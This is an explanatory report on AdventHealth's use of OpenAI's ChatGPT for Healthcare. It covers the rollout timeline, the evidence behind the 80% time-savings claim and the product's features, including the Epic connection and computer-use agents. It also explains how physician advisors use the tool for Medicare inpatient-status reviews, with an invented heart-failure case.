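# AdventHealth's use of ChatGPT for Healthcare

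## What did AdventHealth announce, and when did the rollout begin?

AdventHealth is a faith-based, nonprofit hospital system based in Altamonte Springs, Florida. Its staff use ChatGPT for Healthcare, a workspace that OpenAI sells to hospitals and other health organizations. They use it for tasks ranging from summarizing patients' charts to drafting documents in finance, human resources and IT. The fullest public account is a customer story that OpenAI (2026) published on its website on May 21. The story's headline figure is an 80% reduction in time spent on administrative tasks.

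The rollout began before OpenAI described it at length on May 21. When OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare on January 8, it wrote that the product was "already rolling out" at AdventHealth and seven other institutions, so the deployment began on or before that date. AdventHealth had also used ChatGPT Enterprise, an earlier product that OpenAI sells to large organizations of every kind. Neither company has published the date when AdventHealth started using it.

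### The hospital system

AdventHealth says it was founded in 1973 and that its mission is "Extending the Healing Ministry of Christ." It reports having 57 hospitals in nine states (Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Kansas, Kentucky, North Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin) and more than 105,000 staff. Including its clinics, surgery centers, hospices and home health agencies, it has more than 2,000 care sites. In 2025 it served about 4 million people over 13.5 million encounters, or single contacts such as an office visit or a hospital stay.

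An earlier AdventHealth fact sheet listed 55 hospitals, more than 100,000 staff and nearly 9 million patients a year. The number of hospitals has presumably grown since then. The patient count is now about half what it was, probably because the definition changed. The newer figure counts each person once, however often they visit, while the older one probably counted some people several times.

Both fact sheets list operating revenue of about $17.9 billion, which looks out of date. *Florida nonprofit hospital group surpasses $20B, raises profit margin* (Gordon, 2026) places AdventHealth among the ten largest US hospital groups by revenue. OpenAI's customer story, published a day earlier, describes a system facing tight margins, though tight margins can still be rising.

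### What kind of software this is

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a kind of AI that produces text. The model is trained by adjusting it on a very large body of writing until it is good at predicting what comes next. When given a patient's chart and asked for a summary, it writes the summary piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Nobody has to write rules for that particular chart, so the same product can serve both doctors and accountants.

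The same process can also produce a fabrication, often called a hallucination, which is a statement that the model's sources do not support. A summary might list a drug the patient never took or cite a journal article that does not exist, and the false sentence will usually read as smoothly as the true ones around it. OpenAI promised on its launch page that medical answers would come with citations, including titles, journals and publication dates, so that staff could check them. But Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare, a gen AI workspace* noted that OpenAI did not make clear in its press release whether it had put in guardrails against invented sources.

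Hospitals keep patients' charts in an electronic health record (EHR), software that holds appointment notes, laboratory results, medications and specialists' reports. Epic is a leading supplier. An EHR also logs when staff open and change a chart, and AdventHealth uses those timestamps to measure how long a task takes.

### AI at AdventHealth before ChatGPT

Nearly everything public about the deployment comes from one AdventHealth executive, Rob Purinton. He joined in 2005 and became vice president of analytics and performance improvement, according to Flare Capital's short biography, *Rob Purinton*. He specialized in "lean" work, a method of finding and removing wasted steps in a process. In 2023 he set up a Clinical AI Advisory Board of experts from health care and industry. AdventHealth was also a founding member of the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include Johns Hopkins Medicine,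 the Mayo Clinic, Amazon and Google. Jeff Grainger writes on AdventHealth's site that the coalition brings hospitals, universities and technology companies together to agree on good practice.

On January 5, 2025, Purinton announced on LinkedIn that he had become AdventHealth's chief AI officer, a new position. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth creates new C-suite role* (2025), he was to run AI strategy for the whole system, work with technology companies on new tools, and keep those tools in line with the organization's risk and compliance goals. He later described the job in Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth’s AI chief aims to cut through the ‘uncertainty’ of AI* as making sure that the story of AI in health care turned out to be "a happy one and not a cautionary tale".

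AdventHealth was already using more than 81 AI applications in 2025, according to Jacksonville Business Journal's *AdventHealth’s AI chief outlines careful approach to tech integration in health care*. Some helped radiology staff position patients to get the best image of an organ such as the heart. Others summarized patients' histories for doctors, reduced the number of clicks nurses made in the EHR, or listened to medical visits and drafted the clinical notes (ambient scribes). A speaker biography at Becker's Hospital Review credits Purinton's leadership with "over 80" such applications, though an earlier AdventHealth article describes AI in use there while he was still a vice president. Purinton told Becker's that AdventHealth was mostly using the same types of tools as other health systems.

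His stated approach that year was to go slowly. AdventHealth introduced ambient scribes one medical practice at a time, and doctors tested the software before using it with real patients. Back-office uses moved faster. Purinton told the business press that billing and similar work is further from the patient, so an unreliable tool is less of a concern. ChatGPT's use at AdventHealth fits this pattern. According to OpenAI's customer story, one of the earliest and most measurable uses was utilization management, in which doctors review cases at a desk to check whether a patient's care, such as a hospital admission, meets the criteria for payment.

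Purinton described how AdventHealth vets new tools in a podcast interview that R1, a company that manages billing for hospitals, has published as a transcript. A committee of executives meets four times a year and decides what the system will and will not do with AI. A technical group meets every week, for one to two hours, and rates each proposed tool as low, medium or high risk. Its members ask:

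- whether the tool only saves minutes of desk work or feeds into diagnosis and treatment
- whether a licensed clinician checks the output before it reaches a patient
- whether the tool uses identifiable patient information
- what anyone has reported about its accuracy and bias, and how it performed elsewhere

The group can also require monthly reviews of a tool in case its first rating was wrong. Neither AdventHealth nor OpenAI has published the rating that ChatGPT for Healthcare received, and these criteria would not clearly settle it. Summarizing a chart for a payment review is administrative work that a doctor checks, which points to lower risk. But the task requires patient information, and the same workspace can answer clinical questions.

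Becker's Healthcare Podcast's *Rob Purinton, Chief AI Officer, AdventHealth* (2025) is dated December 9, a month before OpenAI's launch. In the interview, Purinton mentioned ChatGPT only as something everyone already knew how to open for themselves, and he named no OpenAI product in use at AdventHealth. This is weak evidence about timing because the host asked about strategy and governance, not suppliers, and a customer testing an unreleased product may not be free to discuss it.

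### From ChatGPT Enterprise to ChatGPT for Healthcare

According to the customer story, employees were experimenting with chatbots before AdventHealth bought anything from OpenAI, even though formal policies restricted their use. Purinton recalled some who were eager to start and "a very large number of people who were on the sidelines". AdventHealth then adopted ChatGPT Enterprise and, later, ChatGPT for Healthcare, which added data protections and compliance support for regulated work.

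OpenAI did not date either step. ChatGPT for Healthcare was rolling out at AdventHealth by January 8, 2026, and ChatGPT Enterprise came first, so AdventHealth must have had Enterprise by then. It could have had it for weeks or for more than a year. The missing dates make the time savings harder to judge, because a before-and-after comparison requires knowing when the "before" period ended. Some of the gains that OpenAI credits to ChatGPT for Healthcare may have begun under Enterprise.

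On January 8, OpenAI also named HCA Healthcare, Baylor Scott & White Health, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, Boston Children's Hospital, and Stanford Medicine Children's Health. The Decoder noted at the time that OpenAI had not specified how extensively these institutions were using the product, so "rolling out" could have meant a few dozen accounts at AdventHealth or several thousand.

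Purinton also gave a statement for the January launch, which seems to be AdventHealth's first public comment on working with OpenAI. AJMC's *OpenAI for Healthcare Aims to Streamline Clinical Workflows, Reduce Administrative Burden* (2026) reprinted it four days later. He spoke mostly of giving "our consumers", meaning the people AdventHealth serves, clear and timely information with less friction. He also said care teams would get more time. He did not mention payment reviews or give any figures.

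By May the emphasis had moved to staff and paperwork. The customer story covers doctors' case reviews, drafting in the finance, HR and IT departments, and how AdventHealth encouraged people to use the tool. OpenAI wrote that AdventHealth "is deploying" the product, and Becker's Hospital Review likewise reported that it was "deploying the new ChatGPT for Healthcare". The Becker's article mentions that the product launched in January but not that AdventHealth was on the launch list, so a reader could easily think the rollout began in May.

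The latest public statement appeared on September 1, 2026, in OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), which mainly announced a connection between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic's health records. Purinton instead discussed ChatGPT Work, which turns information into reports, presentations and plans, and Codex, which technical teams use to build and improve software. He wrote that giving staff these tools "can reduce routine work" and help put practical ideas into action more quickly, but he gave no results.

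The September announcement lists AdventHealth as a launch partner but does not establish that it has connected its own patient records to ChatGPT. The pilot partner OpenAI quoted on the Epic connection was UCSF Health, and Purinton referred only to "connected business data". The list has seven partners, down from eight in January. Stanford Medicine Children's Health is missing, and OpenAI gave no reason.

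### Whose account it is

OpenAI wrote the May story to win customers, and the page ends with an invitation to join more than a million other businesses. The story quotes only Purinton, who describes a physician who used to finish documentation in the evenings and could now leave work at work. It doesn't name or quote that physician. It also has no account of the new way of working from anyone in finance or HR, or from a physician advisor (the hospital's term for a doctor who reviews cases for payment instead of treating the patient).

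The story is still decent evidence of which products AdventHealth bought, in what order, and which departments use them, because a senior executive put his name to it and would have little reason to misstate those details. It is much weaker evidence of how large the benefits are. OpenAI gains from an impressive number, Purinton is responsible for the program's success, and neither has released the underlying data.

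Press coverage has not added a second source. The Becker's article lists nine points, and those about AdventHealth's use of the product restate OpenAI's text. The article goes further than OpenAI did by stating that AdventHealth "reports an 80% reduction in administrative work". OpenAI described the figure as a reduction in time spent on administrative tasks and did not specify which tasks.

AdventHealth has been more reserved in its own publications. In a 2026 article on the system's website, Viktor Tuparov listed Purinton's predictions for the year, the first being that AI would give time back to caregivers. Tuparov wrote that AdventHealth's early AI efforts had focused on documentation, chart review and administrative preparation, and that every AI initiative had clear measures of success. This broadly matches OpenAI's account, but Tuparov named neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT, and some of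 the description would fit the ambient scribes equally well, so the article can't confirm anything specific to ChatGPT for Healthcare. Purinton's three known statements about OpenAI's tools, from January, May and September, all appeared in OpenAI's publicity.

Neither company has published the number of AdventHealth employees who use ChatGPT for Healthcare, the price, or the length of the contract. The missing user count is probably the most serious gap, because AdventHealth has more than 105,000 staff and a rollout "across its system" could mean 2,000 regular users or 80,000. Without that number, nobody outside the two companies can use the minutes saved on a single task to estimate the total time saved across AdventHealth.

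## What can ChatGPT for Healthcare do that ordinary ChatGPT cannot?

Anyone can ask ordinary ChatGPT a medical question, and by January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were using it for health information, according to Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026). ChatGPT for Healthcare adds a search of medical literature, connections to a hospital's own documents and records, and central control over what each employee can use. Hospitals can also get the contract that US privacy law requires before staff can enter identifiable patient information.

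The language model is not the main difference, and for part of 2026 ordinary ChatGPT had a newer one. On May 5, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ordinary ChatGPT and claimed that users would see fewer fabrications on subjects such as health care, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI’s new GPT-5.5 Instant makes ChatGPT smarter* (2026). Free users got the model too, and OpenAI found that it did about as well on health tests as its most advanced models. But OpenAI wrote on a June help page that GPT-5.5 would not be available in ChatGPT for Healthcare.

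ChatGPT Enterprise, which AdventHealth had first, is closer to ChatGPT for Healthcare than ordinary ChatGPT is. It already offered single sign-on, roles and activity logs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* gives medical search with citations as its example of what the health care version adds to Enterprise. The same kind of search is now also in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version that OpenAI launched in April 2026 for individual US doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, as Pennic reported in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* (2026). The table compares the three products as OpenAI describes them in its help pages and announcements.

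| Function | ChatGPT for Healthcare | ChatGPT Enterprise | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical search with citations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Central control of accounts and roles | Yes | Yes | No, accounts are individual |
| Connection to Epic records | Yes, with approval | Only in workspaces set up for health privacy law | No |
| Plugin for public health care data | Yes | Subject to eligibility | Yes |

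### Medical search with citations

OpenAI illustrated the search on its launch page with a question from a neurologist whose patient's thinking has declined since a stroke. The neurologist types the question and details of the case. The software then chooses which sources to search, so the neurologist doesn't have to pick a database or set filters.

ChatGPT for Healthcare can draw on millions of peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and public health documents. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the version of this feature in ChatGPT for Clinicians includes journals in PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, and a web search restricted to trusted sites. Depending on the question, those sites may include the Food and Drug Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and professional medical societies.

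In systems of this kind, the software adds the passages it finds to the neurologist's question, and the language model writes an answer from the combined text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In OpenAI's illustration, the answer is a table of possible diagnoses with the likelihood of each and the sources behind it. The neurologist can open and check each cited study.

When a model cites from memory, it produces a likely run of words, and the article may not exist. Retrieval reduces this fabrication by putting the real title in the text the model is continuing, so that copying it is usually the most likely next step. The search can also find research published after the model's training ended. The OpenAI spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the company had built special citation tools and used only medical sources for health care citations. That partly answers the question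 reporters raised in January about guardrails against invented sources.

Errors can still get in at several points:

- The search can miss the best study or return a guideline that a newer one has replaced, and the model will then write a well-cited answer from poor material.
- The model can add a sentence from its training between two sentences that come from the sources.
- The citation can be real and the claim still wrong. If a trial enrolled people in the first month after a stroke, its result may not apply to a patient two years later.

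The last kind is probably the hardest to catch, because confirming that the article exists is not enough. Someone has to read it.

OpenAI's own testing found errors even when the software had a good source to work from. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that physicians had rated hundreds of answers to difficult questions based on large US health care datasets. For each of the five data sources tested, the physicians rated more than 93% of the answers "good" or better for accuracy. OpenAI did not break down the rest into fabrications, omissions and other mistakes.

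### Policies, templates and accounts

ChatGPT for Healthcare can connect to Microsoft SharePoint, where many organizations store internal documents, and to other Microsoft programs such as Teams and Outlook. Its answers can then draw on the hospital's own policies and care pathways, which set out the agreed steps for treating a condition. A general model can't have learned a hospital's unpublished rules in training, so if a nurse asks which form to fill in before a transfer, it can only describe what hospitals usually do. For the neurologist's question, ChatGPT for Healthcare could combine published research with the hospital's own stroke pathway.

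These connections keep existing staff permissions, so an employee who cannot open a document in SharePoint should not be able to get its contents through ChatGPT. But they depend heavily on well-organized files. If a hospital keeps a 2022 policy in the same folder as its 2025 replacement, the search could return either one.

Templates, a simpler feature, are prewritten instructions for documents that staff produce repeatedly, such as discharge summaries, letters, patient instructions and requests for prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment). OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* offers a starter set for clinicians. A user of ordinary ChatGPT could get much of the benefit by saving the same instructions in a text file, but shared templates let a whole hospital department work from one version, so a correction reaches everyone.

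Central control matters more in an organization as large as AdventHealth. Employees sign in with their usual work account, and the hospital's staff directory can create and remove ChatGPT accounts as people join and leave. Administrators can also limit functions by role. OpenAI's example is turning on medical search only for clinicians or clinical reviewers. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced similar controls over plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software and data.

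Each hospital pays for the advanced functions from a pool of credits that all its users share, with no cap on any one person. OpenAI bases the price on ChatGPT Enterprise pricing and gives quotes only through its sales team.

### The connection to Epic

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI introduced a plugin that lets ChatGPT for Healthcare retrieve information from a hospital's Epic records, including notes, medications, diagnoses, past visits and laboratory results. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, or which recent results to look at before an appointment. ChatGPT writes a summary and cites the parts of the chart that support it. Some hospitals can also place ChatGPT inside the Epic screen, so staff don't have to switch windows.

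The connection does not come switched on. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, a hospital sets it up as follows:

1. The hospital gets two identification codes from OpenAI, one for a test version of its Epic system and one for the live version.
2. Its Epic staff enter the test code in Epic Downloads, where hospitals obtain add-on software, and request OpenAI's app. Once OpenAI approves the request, they turn the app on in the test system.
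3. A ChatGPT administrator creates a plugin from OpenAI's Epic template, gives it a name such as "Epic Staging" and enters the web address from which the test system supplies records. The records arrive in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data.
4. The administrator decides which roles may use the plugin and publishes it.
5. Test users connect with test accounts and try out the plugin on invented patients.
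6. If the tests succeed, the hospital goes through the same steps for the live system, under a different name such as "Epic Production".

After the plugin is published, each clinician has to select "Connect" and sign in with a personal Epic account before ChatGPT can access any charts. They sign in on the hospital's own Epic page through OAuth, a standard way to give one program limited access to another without sharing the user's password. The clinician can then ask about a patient by name or record number. ChatGPT can retrieve only charts that Epic would let that clinician open.

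The connection is read-only, so ChatGPT can retrieve information through it but cannot change a record, order a test or send a message to a patient. A false statement in a summary therefore stays out of the chart unless a person puts it there. It can still mislead whoever reads the summary, and OpenAI tells clinicians to check the original record and its dates before relying on an answer. If a doctor wants to keep a draft that ChatGPT has written, someone has to move it into the record by other means, which takes time.

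A second plugin launched the same day. Healthcare Public Data connects ChatGPT to nine official sources, five of which OpenAI named in its announcement:

- PubMed, for medical research
- ClinicalTrials.gov, for studies that are planned, under way or finished
- DailyMed, for current drug labels and warnings
- RxNorm, for standard drug names and codes
- CMS Coverage, for the rules on what Medicare pays for

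Medical search already did some of this, but the plugin can retrieve a specific record, field or version, while an ordinary search returns passages of text. A pharmacist can ask for the latest label of a particular drug, and a research team can compare the entry criteria of several trials that are recruiting. The version matters particularly for coverage rules, because Medicare revises them and an answer based on an old rule could contain an error that is hard to notice. The plugin does not access patients' charts, which is presumably why OpenAI also offers it to individual clinicians.

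### Computer-use agents and the November plugins

The features described so far retrieve information or write text. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI added computer-use agents, which operate other software by clicking and typing. OpenAI's announcement, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, also covered better clinical answers and new plugins.

An agent works in a loop. The model uses a picture of the screen to work out where the task stands and what to do next, then issues an action, such as clicking a button or typing a few words. The software carries out the action and supplies a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs a person. OpenAI wrote that an early agent of this type would ask the user to confirm sensitive steps, such as entering login details. That agent completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer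 use on which people scored 72.4%. The technology has improved a great deal since. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models behind the November agents, came out in September and beat OpenAI's previous best model on a wide range of tests, according to Fortune (2026).

The main example in OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) is a request for an MRI scan. The insurer wants information that is already in the patient's record, but an employee has to find it and enter it again on the insurer's website. An agent could do both. The Epic connection could help only with finding the information, since it is read-only and doesn't reach the insurer's site.

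Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, describes an example from OpenAI's tests involving a child with a fracture. The agent read the fracture notes and the records of the child's weight, which affects the ibuprofen dose. It then drafted a message to the child's caregiver with dosing instructions and cast care advice, and wrote a separate note for the chart. It left the message unsent and the note unsigned so a clinician could review both.

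The agents can do more than the Epic plugin because they do not depend on a purpose-built data connection (an API). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises a model that can work across websites, desktop programs and internal tools without one. An agent could in principle change a chart if the account it used had permission. The safeguard in the fracture example was that the agent stopped at a draft, whereas the Epic plugin cannot write to the record at all. Hospitals can require approvals, restrict what an agent may open and log its actions, so the agents' safety depends heavily on how each hospital sets these controls.

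Working through the screen is also harder than working from clean text, which is why HealthRex built *SimEHR*, a simulated health record for testing agents. According to *SimEHR*, most tests of medical AI give the model relevant information that has already been gathered and formatted. In a real health record, the agent has to find the right tab, read scanned reports and notice abnormal results that nobody flagged. Even a completed order may have no effect if the agent leaves it as a draft. A model that summarizes supplied chart text very well could therefore still do poorly when it has to operate the record itself, so OpenAI's good results for the Epic connection can't be assumed to apply to the agents. OpenAI tested the agents separately on simulated inbox tasks, and physicians rated nearly all of the work safe.

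Pennic lists 21 new plugins, including UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors consult; Availity, which carries information between hospitals and insurers; and Redox, which moves data between health care programs. Others deal with medical coding, drug prescriptions or prices. Two have names ending in "Integration Specs" and "Overview", so they may supply technical documentation instead of performing tasks. A hospital would be unlikely to need all 21, and some presumably require a separate subscription.

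Like the medical search, the agents are also available outside ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI offers them in ChatGPT for Clinicians and to developers who build their own products.

### Which models, and which functions, AdventHealth has used

When ChatGPT for Healthcare launched in January, all of OpenAI's health care products ran on GPT-5.2. In November, the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna. The model used between those dates is harder to establish, and OpenAI did not name one in the May account of AdventHealth or the September announcement.

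When OpenAI published the 80% figure in May, AdventHealth's staff seem to have been using GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or something in between. The best clues are the help page that ruled out GPT-5.5 and the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians on GPT-5.4 a month earlier. The May claims are therefore about older models than those OpenAI promoted in November, and about a product without the Epic connection or the new agents. The newer models may well save more time and make fewer mistakes, but the May results are not evidence of that.

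AdventHealth has confirmed using far fewer functions than OpenAI lists. According to the May account, physician advisors used ChatGPT for Healthcare to summarize charts, pick out relevant clinical details and draft the reasoning for a decision. Staff in other departments also used it to put policies into a usable format and turn notes into lists of next steps. Purinton has since publicly mentioned ChatGPT Work and Codex, but not the medical search, the public data plugin or the computer-use agents. OpenAI named Abridge, Ambience, Cigna Healthcare and CVS Health as its partners in developing the agents.

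The Epic connection does not explain AdventHealth's best-known use of ChatGPT, which is summarizing charts. Physician advisors there were producing the summaries by May, more than three months before OpenAI announced the connection. HLTH's *OpenAI Integrates ChatGPT With Epic EHRs* (2026) reported that UCSF Health was still piloting the connection in September, and AdventHealth has not announced that it has connected its own records. OpenAI did not explain how the text of the charts got into ChatGPT. The advisors could have pasted it in or uploaded files, or AdventHealth could have built its own link with OpenAI's developer tools, which other organizations were already using for chart summaries in January.

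If a doctor has to find the right notes and paste them in, that takes up some of the time the summary is meant to save. The summary can also cover only what the doctor pasted, so it will miss any test result left out, however good the model is. A custom link to the patient's records could avoid the copying, but it might still leave out some documents, such as scanned letters from another hospital.

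## How does it change a physician advisor's review of a hospital case?

Physician advisors at AdventHealth use ChatGPT for Healthcare to prepare their case reviews, but they still make the decisions. Without it, a review often takes about 10 minutes, according to OpenAI. OpenAI did not specify which decisions they use it for, but physician advisors typically decide whether a patient's stay qualifies for payment as an inpatient admission.

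### Why a hospital has to justify an admission

Two patients in neighboring beds can receive the same care but have different statuses, which matter mostly for the bill. An inpatient is someone a doctor has formally admitted. An outpatient under observation is someone the hospital is treating and monitoring while doctors decide whether an admission is necessary.

Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for inpatient and outpatient care through separate parts. According to the *Fact Sheet* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, Part A pays for an inpatient stay at a rate set in advance based on the patient's diagnoses, procedures and severity of illness. Part B pays for outpatient care, partly in packages and partly item by item. For a short stay, the inpatient payment is usually larger.

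The choice between inpatient and observation status also affects what patients pay. Patients under observation generally owe 20% of Part B charges, according to The Hospitalist. Medicare covers skilled nursing facility care only after three days as an inpatient, and days under observation do not count, so a patient could spend most of a week in the hospital and still have to pay for the nursing facility. Medicare patients won the right in court to challenge a change from inpatient to observation status, according to the Society of Hospital Medicine.

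Hospitals can get the status wrong in either direction. Fortune (2024) cites a federal inspector general's estimate that Medicare may have paid nearly $3 billion in 2014 for short stays that hospitals wrongly billed as inpatient. A hospital that is too cautious about billing stays as inpatient loses income and may leave its patients with larger bills.

Hospitals use utilization management to try to get this right before they send the bill. Case managers or other staff compare the patient's record with the criteria for admission, most often in the first 24 hours, according to ACEP, the emergency physicians' association. They can settle clear cases themselves and typically send doubtful ones to a physician advisor, who can make a medical judgment, call the treating doctor and, if necessary, argue the case with a doctor at the insurer.

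Physician advisors can't simply overrule the treating doctor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a hospital's review committee must consult that doctor before it finds an admission medically unnecessary. One committee member can make the finding if the doctor agrees or gives no view. Otherwise, at least two members must make it.

### Medicare's two-midnight rule

CMS introduced the two-midnight rule in October 2013, after its auditors found many short inpatient stays that should have been outpatient care. Hospitals had also complained about long observation stays and billing disputes. Under the rule, inpatient payment is generally appropriate if the admitting doctor expects the patient to need hospital care that crosses two midnights and the medical record supports that expectation.

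The regulation, which CMS reproduces in a history of its admission standards, lists what the doctor should consider: the patient's history and other illnesses, the severity of the symptoms, current medical needs, and the risk that something will go wrong. These factors "must be documented in the medical record," so the hospital can be left without a valid claim if the doctor had good reasons for the admission but didn't write them down.

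The expected length of a stay matters more than its actual length. A stay can still qualify if the patient dies, moves to another hospital or recovers unexpectedly fast. Medicare also makes exceptions for some shorter stays, including those for newly started mechanical ventilation and for operations on its list of procedures covered only as inpatient care, though CMS began phasing out that list in 2026. Since 2016, doctors have also been able to justify shorter admissions case by case.

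Counting midnights instead of hours makes the start time very important. A patient whose treatment begins at 11 p.m. reaches the second midnight after 25 hours, but one whose treatment begins two hours later reaches it after 47. Reviewers consider time in the emergency department, even though the patient was still an outpatient there.

CMS's *Hospital Patient Status Review Frequently Asked Questions* describes how Medicare enforces the rule. Since September 1, 2025, its regional contractors have reviewed short stays at hospitals whose billing looks unusual, generally before Medicare pays. They request 20 to 40 claims per round, for up to three rounds. Registered nurses read the records and can ask a medical director about difficult ones. After a denial, the hospital can appeal or bill some of the services under Part B.

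Some details may change in 2027. *CMS Issues Sweeping CY 2027 Hospital OPPS/Ambulatory Surgical Center Proposed Rule* (Franco, Hananoki and Brossi, 2026) lists utilization management among the targets of CMS's July proposal. *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reported in November that CMS had moderated its main policy changes but largely kept them.

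### InterQual, MCG and other insurers

Many hospitals and private insurers also use commercial criteria. The two best-known sets are InterQual, owned by the health services company Optum, and MCG. Both are large libraries of checklists arranged by condition. For heart failure, a reviewer might have to record the patient's oxygen level, the response to the first treatment and whether the patient still needs intravenous drugs. The answers show whether the case meets the criteria for inpatient care.

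Medicare does not require a patient to pass such a checklist. CMS wrote that its contractors will not use commercial screening tools in these reviews, and CMS (2025) removed an instruction that had required their use. A Medicare patient can therefore fail the InterQual criteria and still qualify as an inpatient if the doctor reasonably expected a stay of two midnights.

The position is less clear for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff, argues that CMS has told these plans since 2013 to follow the two-midnight rule. But in its guidance, CMS answered a question about insurers still pushing for observation after a patient has stayed two midnights. Greiner (2025), in *Special Topics in Contemporary Utilization Management*, cites research showing that observation stays have become more common and longer across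 all insurers, with the largest increases in Medicare Advantage.

A physician advisor therefore has to know who is paying before deciding which criteria apply, and a language model that drafts the reasoning needs the same information. OpenAI did not say which criteria AdventHealth's advisors use or whether the advisors give those criteria to the model. InterQual and MCG are proprietary, so a model relying only on its training data could easily apply an old or garbled version.

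### The four steps of the review

OpenAI divides the review into reading the chart, identifying relevant details, checking the criteria and drafting a structured rationale. It has not published AdventHealth's instructions to the model or a sample of the model's output, so outsiders have to infer some of what happens at each step.

Reading the chart probably changes the most. Even a two-day stay can produce dozens of notes, some almost word-for-word repeats of earlier ones, along with test results and a log of every drug dose. The model turns this into a structured summary, so the advisor no longer has to read everything in order. The advisor should still read the original entries the decision depends on and check that the model had the whole chart.

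The physician advisor next needs the relevant details, which for an admission decision include when treatment began, how ill the patient was then, and what the treating doctor planned. The model can find these in scattered notes and could list the source of each one. The advisor has to decide how much they matter. A slightly abnormal kidney test may mean little in one patient but justify another night of monitoring in someone taking strong diuretics (drugs that make the body shed fluid).

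OpenAI's account is least clear about who or what checks the criteria. It lists this step in the 10-minute review, but not among the tasks ChatGPT does for advisors. They may still do it themselves or use separate software, such as Optum's product for automating InterQual reviews. But drafting a rationale is hard without comparing the patient with some standard, so ChatGPT presumably does at least a rough version of this step. The doctor then has to confirm that it used the right standard for the patient's insurer.

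Finally, the model drafts the rationale, and the doctor corrects it and decides. OpenAI wrote that the clinician "remains responsible for final judgment". If the doctor concludes that the chart does not support an admission, they still have to call the treating colleague, and the software does not shorten that call.

A physician advisor who starts from a draft may also see a conclusion before forming their own opinion from the chart. This could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

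### An invented case of heart failure

The patient, chart and draft in this example are invented. A 74-year-old woman with traditional Medicare comes to the hospital with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body. A physician advisor reviews her case late on Tuesday morning.

| Time | Entry in the chart |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9:40 p.m. | Arrives in the emergency department short of breath, 9 pounds heavier than a week ago. Oxygen saturation 86% without extra oxygen. |
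| Monday, 10:30 p.m. | First dose of furosemide, a diuretic, through a vein. Starts oxygen. |
| Monday, 11:15 p.m. | Chest X-ray shows fluid in the lungs. Creatinine 1.9, usually 1.2, a sign of strained kidneys. |
| Tuesday, 8:05 a.m. | Still on oxygen. Treating doctor orders inpatient admission and expects to continue furosemide through a vein until Wednesday morning, with repeat kidney tests. |

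The model produces this draft:

> A 74-year-old woman has worsening heart failure, low oxygen, fluid in the lungs and reduced kidney function. Her hospital care began Tuesday at 8:05 a.m., and the treating physician expects her to need IV treatment until Wednesday morning. The expected stay crosses only one midnight, so it does not meet the two-midnight benchmark. The recommendation is observation.

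The medical facts are right, but the start time is wrong. The model used the time of the admission order, although treatment had begun at 10:30 p.m. on Monday. With the correct time, the expected stay crosses both Monday's and Tuesday's midnight, and the chart supports an inpatient admission, which reverses the model's recommendation.

The physician advisor could find the error in seconds by looking up the time of the first furosemide dose. Proofreading the draft would not reveal it, because the conclusion follows from the wrong time.

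If the advisor misses it, the treating doctor can still object, but might assume the advisor knows the payment rules better. Suppose they agree to switch the patient to observation on Tuesday. She then gets worse, becomes an inpatient again on Wednesday and leaves for a skilled nursing facility on Friday. She now has two inpatient days instead of three (Medicare doesn't count the day of discharge), so Medicare will not cover the nursing facility.

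An omission could cause the opposite mistake. If an emergency doctor had written at 7:30 a.m. on Tuesday that the patient was breathing well without oxygen and could probably go home that evening, and the summary left this out, the draft would make the case for admission look stronger than it was. A Medicare reviewer who read the full chart might then deny the claim. The same note at 4 p.m. would matter much less, because the rule depends on what the admitting doctor could reasonably expect at the time of admission. The summary therefore also has to get the order of events right.

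### Where a language model suits the work

Much of the review consists of finding particular facts in long text, which language models do well. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (Goodman, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could use the admission notes of 2,087 patients at 13 hospitals to identify those who had lived in a long-term care facility, such as a nursing home, during the previous year. Compared with human review, the model found at least 96% of those patients and correctly ruled out at least 93% of the others. It also found mistakes by the human reviewers.

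Explicit criteria also help. Duke University's health system built an assistant for prior authorization requests. According to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, an employee enters the patient's record number, and the software retrieves the chart and combines it with the insurer's requirements. A language model then evaluates whether the patient meets those requirements. Dutta (2026), in *Implementation and Evaluation of an AI-Based Prior Authorization Assistant*, reported initial accuracy of 100% for the multiple sclerosis drug Ocrevus and 99% for Botox as a migraine treatment.

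These results are encouraging for the reading and fact-finding parts of a physician advisor's review, but they are weaker evidence about the decision itself. Applying the two-midnight rule requires judging whether a doctor's prediction was reasonable, which is different from finding a fact about the past, such as whether a patient lived in a nursing home. There seems to be no published study of how well a language model chooses between inpatient and observation status.

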